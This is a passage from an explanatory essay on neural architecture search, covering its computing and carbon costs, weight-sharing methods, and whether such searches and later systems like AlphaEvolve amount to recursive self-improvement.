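| Weights (millions) | 164 | 43 |
| FLOPs (billions) | 69 | 38 |
| Time per training step on TPUs | 1.1 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Training memory per TPU core | 7.3 GB | 16.6 GB |

(These FLOP counts are about twice as high as Tan and Le's for the same networks, apparently because Bello and colleagues counted each multiplication and addition separately.)

EfficientNet-B6 has 3.8 times fewer weights and needs 1.8 times fewer FLOPs, yet it is much slower to train. It relies on a kind of convolution that does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, so the chip spends much of its time moving data. Tan and Le's search score counted FLOPs but not speed on a TPU, so the search optimized for the wrong thing if the goal was fast training on these chips.

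The largest EfficientNet also remained the most accurate network in the comparison, at 84.7% against 84.4% for the best ResNet-RS. Bello and colleagues still thought architectural changes were useful, though they believed training and scaling could matter more. They pointed out that training techniques can be specific to one task, so improvements from a better architecture may carry over more widely. Their results suggest that earlier comparisons overstated the benefit of searching, but don't show that the benefit was zero.

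### The computing bill

Zoph and Le's image search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, and the NASNet search used 500 GPUs for four days. Zoph and colleagues gave the totals as 22,400 and 2,000 "GPU-hours", but those figures are GPU-days. In GPU-hours, the totals are 537,600 and 48,000. Pham and colleagues reported that the NASNet search used 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, which confirms that the unit was a mistake.

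The 2016 search used an average of about 42 GPU-hours per child network, compared with about 2.4 for NASNet. NASNet's child networks were small and trained for fewer epochs, and its GPUs were newer.

Both searches threw each child's weights away after measuring its accuracy. ENAS avoids this by having all the candidates share one set of weights. It uses a single large network that contains every option at every position, and each candidate is a path through that network. If two candidates both use a 3×3 convolution at layer 4, they use the same stored weights there. One of Pham and colleagues' search spaces had 12 layers with six possible operations each, plus optional skip connections. That allows about 1.6 × 10²⁹ networks, but the system stores only 72 operations.

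The search alternates between two phases:

1. The system goes through the training pictures in small batches. For each batch, the controller samples a candidate, and training updates only the weights on that candidate's path.
2. The system freezes the shared weights and trains the controller. It scores each sampled candidate on one batch of validation pictures, which takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to train a network.

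At the end, the system samples several candidates, picks the one that scores best with the shared weights, and trains it from scratch. Searching for a pair of cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU. The cells had an error of 2.89%, compared with NASNet's 2.65%.

DARTS also shares weights but needs no controller. At each position it runs all the options and blends their outputs, for example 50% of a convolution, 30% of a pooling operation and 20% of another convolution. These percentages can vary smoothly, so gradient-based training can adjust them along with the weights. The final network keeps the options with the largest percentages.

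But shared weights give only a rough idea of how good a candidate is. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance, because other candidates keep changing the same weights. Searches may also need several attempts, which takes more compute. When the developers of DARTS reran ENAS, they used six GPU-days in total and got an error of 2.91%.

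Li and Talwalkar combined weight sharing with random search. They trained the shared weights on random candidates, used those weights to score thousands more, and retrained the best. The average error was 2.85% in their main run and 2.92% over six runs, close to ENAS's error. This suggests that most of ENAS's efficiency came from the shared weights, not its trained controller. Pham and colleagues had called training the controller "crucial" because a version without that training had an error of 8.92%. But in that test they seem to have measured the shared network directly, without picking a good candidate and retraining it.

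| Search | Cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS, as published | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, rerun | 6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS | 5 | 2.76% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

The computing figures are only roughly comparable, since the hardware and search spaces differed. Even so, the searches in the table that used the most computing improved on DARTS by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points and used at least 400 times as much computing.

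### The emissions dispute

The best-known criticism of these costs concerned the search that produced the Evolved Transformer, a language network. In 2019 the Google researchers David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le ran this search, using evolution to improve the Transformer, the human-designed architecture behind most modern language models.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that running this search on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre would emit 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. The search had raised the best English-to-German translation score by 0.1 BLEU. Strubell and her colleagues also worried that such expensive research would shut out people at universities who had good ideas but too little computing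 power to test them.

Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the real figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the earlier estimate. Most of them worked at Google, and they included all three researchers behind the original search, so they had an interest in the answer. But they also knew what had been run, and they showed their calculations.

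Most of the difference arose because Strubell and colleagues mistakenly assumed that the search trained full-size Transformers, when it had used a small proxy task. The smaller model cut the computation in each training step by a factor of about 2.3, and smaller batches of text cut it by another factor of 8. Correcting for both lowers the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2. The remaining reduction, to 3.2 tonnes, came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre, even though the electricity was slightly more carbon-intensive than the American average.

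The 15.2 tonnes is therefore the corrected estimate for an average data centre, which is what Strubell and colleagues had asked about, and the 3.2 tonnes is an estimate for the search Google ran. Patterson and colleagues accepted some of the blame, because the original paper had scattered the necessary details over several sections. Another clue was in the 2019 estimates themselves, where Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would take 32,623 hours on a single TPU, which is almost exactly right, but 274,120 hours on *eight* GPUs.

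Patterson and colleagues argued that the search had prevented more emissions than it caused. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot whose training emitted 96 tonnes. They estimated that training it with an ordinary Transformer would have emitted 48.5 tonnes more, about 15 times the emissions of the search. Nobody trained that version of Meena, so the saving is hypothetical, and the estimate may be too high. It implies that the new design cut energy use by a third, but the cut was a quarter in their translation comparison on TPUs. A cut of a quarter would still have saved about 32 tonnes, ten times what the search emitted.

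This is a good defence of one search whose result Google reused in a very large model. It applies less to searches whose results nobody reuses, and it doesn't cover the 2016 image search, which took about 16 times as many chip-days on older hardware. The 3.2-tonne figure also excludes emissions from making the chips.

### Searching within trained language models

The original kind of search is impractical for large language models because it would mean training thousands of them to compare their designs. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 just once took about 148,000 GPU-days by Patterson and colleagues' figures, more than six times as much as Zoph and Le's entire search.

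Recent searches therefore tend to start from an already trained model. Puzzle, a method the chipmaker Nvidia published in 2024, prepares replacements for each layer that need less memory or computation, and trains each one to imitate the original layer. It then calculates which combination should preserve the most quality within given limits on memory and speed. Nvidia used it to shrink a version of Meta's Llama from 70 billion weights to 51 billion, which roughly doubled the amount of text the model could produce in a given time.

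Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron, from 2025, combined weight sharing with design by hand. Its developers wanted to use less full attention, which relates each word to all the earlier ones and so takes a lot of computation on long texts. They used a shared-weight network to find the few layers where full attention mattered most, and for the others they designed a block themselves that needed less computation. On very long texts, Jet-Nemotron could generate output up to about 50 times as fast as comparable models.

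## Whether this was a step towards recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and expected an intelligence explosion to follow. Google's 2017 announcement that its neural networks were designing other neural networks could easily be read as a small beginning of that process.

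### Three views of the work

Whether architecture search was a step towards recursive self-improvement depends partly on the definition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that some people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could cover almost every technology in history. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) counts even ordinary training as a kind of self-improvement, because a program finds the best weights without human intervention. In the 2010s, people still mostly chose the architecture, the data, the training goal and the code, but researchers have since begun to automate those choices too. On this view, architecture search was an early case of recursive self-improvement, because it let a program choose the architecture.

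The opposite view is that Google Brain's programs optimized within a fixed space and that there was no loop of self-improvement. The researchers' own writing partly supports this. Real and colleagues compared AutoML-Zero with 1980s work on self-improving programs and said that they had "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". They also thought that architecture search relied so heavily on human-designed parts that it favoured existing kinds of network. Designing a good search space took researchers so much effort that it undermined the aim of saving their time.

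The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the usual picture of self-improvement is too simple. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that studies of superintelligence typically imagine a system that acts as a single rational mind. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, from his newsletter, instead describes AI research as a process spread across many people and tools, in which each bit of automation removes some friction and speeds up the whole. He puts AutoML platforms, which handle routine work such as checking data and tuning settings, at one end of a spectrum, and architecture search near the other, among the tools that can produce something new. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming.

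Drexler's view is compatible with either of the others, since a tool can speed up research without improving itself. The other two views conflict on factual questions: whether the results improved the search program, whether it could go beyond the options people gave it, and whether each round of improvement yields less than the one before.

### Did the results improve the searcher?

Zoph and Le's controller was a recurrent network, and one of their searches designed recurrent cells. They could have built a second controller from the best cell and run the search again, but they reported no such experiment. Doing so would probably have achieved little, because nearly all the computing went into training child networks, and in the later search spaces even random search came close to the trained controllers. The evolutionary searches had no trained searcher to improve, since they chose parents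 and made mutations using simple rules written by people.

The searches also mostly improved abilities that don't help anyone design a network. NASNet and EfficientNet, for example, were better at recognizing pictures. A better language model might help, because it can read papers and write code. The team's most relevant search is therefore the one in *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), which looked for a more efficient architecture for language models. But that search started from copies of the original, human-designed Transformer, not from the Evolved Transformer, which So and Le had found by search two years earlier.

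A loop of this kind did appear in AlphaEvolve, a coding agent Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Gemini proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which programs to show Gemini for its next proposals. Gemini's suggestions replace the random mutations used in AmoebaNet and AutoML-Zero.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved is part of the software that trains Gemini. It found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. (These figures imply that the operation had taken only about 5% of the training time.) AlphaEvolve also did worse when it was given only a small language model, so a better Gemini should make AlphaEvolve better at searching. None of the Google Brain searches had shown either link.

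The loop was still weak. Cutting training time by 1% makes Gemini cheaper to train, but makes it more capable only if Google uses the saving for further training. At 1% per round, doubling the efficiency of training would take 69 rounds, and AlphaEvolve's developers said that each round took months. The loop also extended to hardware. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that it had built AlphaEvolve's simplification of an arithmetic circuit into an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reported that the company now regularly used the agent to optimize the design of its next generation of TPUs, but gave no new figure for Gemini's training.

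Another much-discussed system, autoresearch, was like the 2016 controller in that it did not improve itself. Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, left an AI coding agent for two days to improve the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Kahn notes that the agent was working on a different and much less sophisticated model, so its own abilities stayed the same. Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to go further by having groups of agents tune small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones.

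A direct test would be to run the same search twice with the same amount of compute, once with the original model and once with the model the search had improved. If the improved model found clearly better changes, the self-improvement loop would be real, and the size of the difference would show how strong it was. AlphaEvolve's test with a small model comes fairly close, but AlphaEvolve did not create the gap between the two models in that test.

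### Could the search leave its space?

The 2016 controller could choose filters up to 7 pixels high, but it could not create a new kind of layer. Later searches were less restricted, especially Primer's. Its candidates were programs made from basic functions of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these functions, but the search could build it from simpler ones.

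With that much freedom, most programs were useless. Of random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. So and colleagues found it infeasible to start from random programs, which is why they began with the Transformer. The search then tested about 25,000 candidates. The winner contained some pointless steps, such as multiplying values by −1.12, and So and colleagues worked out which of its changes were useful in general. Two stood out:

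- The Transformer sets negative values to zero at one point in each layer. Primer also squares the positive ones, so −2 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 9.
- Before attention compares the words in a text, Primer blends the values for each word with those for the two words before it.

Researchers had studied similar functions before, but as far as So and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that squaring helped in a Transformer or had put the blending step in this place. A search could therefore find something useful that experts had missed. But the result was a small change to a human design, and the program could alter only the architecture. People still chose the data, the training method and the measure of success.

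Autoresearch had fewer limits, but some critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML. He replied that earlier architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent was a language model that could write arbitrary code, learn from its previous experiments and use the internet. He is right that an agent can make a wider range of changes. An AutoML system usually depends on random variation or evolution to decide what to try, while an agent can read a paper and form a hypothesis. But "useless" is too harsh, because architecture search had produced some of the best image networks of its time.

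Autoresearch also had limits. Its agent worked on a training program of just 630 lines. The analyst Janakiram MSV, whom Kahn cites, described the set-up as one file that the agent can change, one measurable goal and a fixed time for each experiment. Karpathy no longer had to list the possible designs, but he still chose the problem and decided what counted as an improvement.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments in eight research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test described each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, also attempted the tasks with the same coding agent. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The 2016 image search used about that many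 GPU-hours on each child network it tested, though on much slower chips.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with this computing as the best human attempt on each task. If the best expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model with that advantage would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above the human level. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The Google Brain papers compared finished networks with human designs. They did not show that a program could choose experiments better than a researcher, and their searches typically needed thousands of trials.

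Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had new ideas. They had another AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- *Composed* submissions combined known parts in a new way.
- *Modified* submissions changed the structure of a known part.
- *Invented* submissions had a part with no precedent in the literature.

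None of the 540 was Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. None of the human experts' submissions was Invented either; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Forty hours of computing on a set problem may be too little for invention, so the result doesn't show whether the models are less able to invent than people.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the models relied on a human-supplied measure of success by withholding the scoring method and validation data on four tasks. Two models nearly always built their own tests, but their efficiency fell by roughly half. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. *TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

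That choice may matter more than the range of designs a program can write. To settle the point, an AI system would have to choose its own research problem, decide how to measure progress, and develop a method with no close precedent that other researchers then found useful. Such a system would be doing more than optimizing within a search space that people had defined. Failing this test would not rule out a self-improvement loop, because a search could keep improving its own model for some time with known parts.

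### Do the gains shrink?

Even when each improvement helps to find the next, the improvements can run out. Primer is a useful example because its reported gain was large. So and colleagues compared it with T5, an earlier Google model, at 537 million weights, and found that T5 needed 4.2 times as much computing to reach the same quality. They also tested a version of T5 with several newer, human-designed improvements. The figures below are in TPU hours.

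| Perplexity reached | Original T5 | T5 with newer human improvements | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

Human-designed improvements to T5 had already cut the computing needed to reach the first target by a factor of 3.4, and Primer was only 1.2 times as efficient as the improved T5. At the harder target, Primer was twice as efficient as the same model. When model size is fixed, the weaker design makes ever slower progress late in training, so a longer comparison favours the better one. So and colleagues acknowledged this, and used T5's published training schedule so that they could not choose a training length that favoured Primer.

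At a larger size, 1.9 billion weights, Primer still matched a Transformer while using a third of the computing, both in predicting text and on a set of 27 other tasks. The earlier 4.2-fold saving was measured against a different baseline, so the fall to threefold doesn't by itself show that the advantage was shrinking. In tests on models of 23 million to 385 million weights, the saving stayed roughly constant as long as each model was the best size for its computing budget. But the largest Primer was about 90 times smaller than GPT-3, and these results don't show whether the saving would hold at that scale or beyond.

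A saving like this could also speed up the search itself. If candidates train 4.2 times faster, the same chips can test 4.2 times as many. Later gains would then depend on how much the extra tests find. The table below illustrates two cases with invented numbers, except for the first gain of 4.2, which is Primer's. In one case, each round's gain is the square root of the previous one (4.2, then 2.05, then 1.43). In the other, every round's gain is 4.2.

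| Round | Total gain if each gain is the square root of the last | Total gain if every round gives 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 74 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 311 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 1,307 |
| No end | 17.6 | no limit |

In the shrinking case, the total approaches 4.2 raised to the power 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 4.2², or about 17.6. Even an endless series of rounds would therefore achieve no more than two rounds do in the constant case. In intermediate cases, growth slows but the total still increases without limit.

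The length of the rounds matters too. Suppose that every round gives an improvement of 4.2 times and makes the next round 4.2 times as fast. If the first round takes a year, the second takes about 12 weeks and the third about 3. All the rounds together, however many there are, would fit into about 1.31 years. This is the mathematical form of an intelligence explosion, though in practice something would limit it, such as the supply of chips or data.

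Google Brain's searches for image models look more like the shrinking case, at least within one search space. AmoebaNet, found by searching for the same kind of cells with a different method, was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than NASNet at the same size. EfficientNet was a larger advance in efficiency, but only after people had changed the search space and the scoring and worked out a rule for enlarging the resulting network.

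Cunningham and colleagues give a general condition for a loop that speeds itself up. In a simplified notation it is:

$$a+b\times c>1$$

The quantity a is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms directly raise the yearly amount of further improvement. It may be low because researchers find the easy ideas first. The quantity b is the percentage by which 1% more AI capability speeds up research on algorithms, and c is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms raise AI capability. If the sum is exactly 1, algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate. If it is below 1, the rate falls over time unless people add more researchers or computing.

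For a network that only classifies pictures, b is about zero. An explosion then depends on a alone, and studies of past progress in software and AI suggest that a is below 1. This is the best argument that the Google Brain searches could not have started an explosion, however good their results. Language models have changed b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and it appears to be rising.

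That estimate leaves out improvements in the choice of experiments. On *TasteVal*, the models' efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that if the same trend held in the leading laboratories and AI directed all the experiments there, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range of values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

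Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, and another of their results points to slower progress. When they ignored how much computing was used and looked only at the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration, with performance doubling about every 15 months throughout the period from 2023. Models have quickly become better at reaching a good result with little computing, but their best results have improved more slowly.

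AI companies have most of the data that could settle this question. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Several years of such figures, adjusted for growth in staff and chips, would show whether each round of improvement made the next one larger or smaller.
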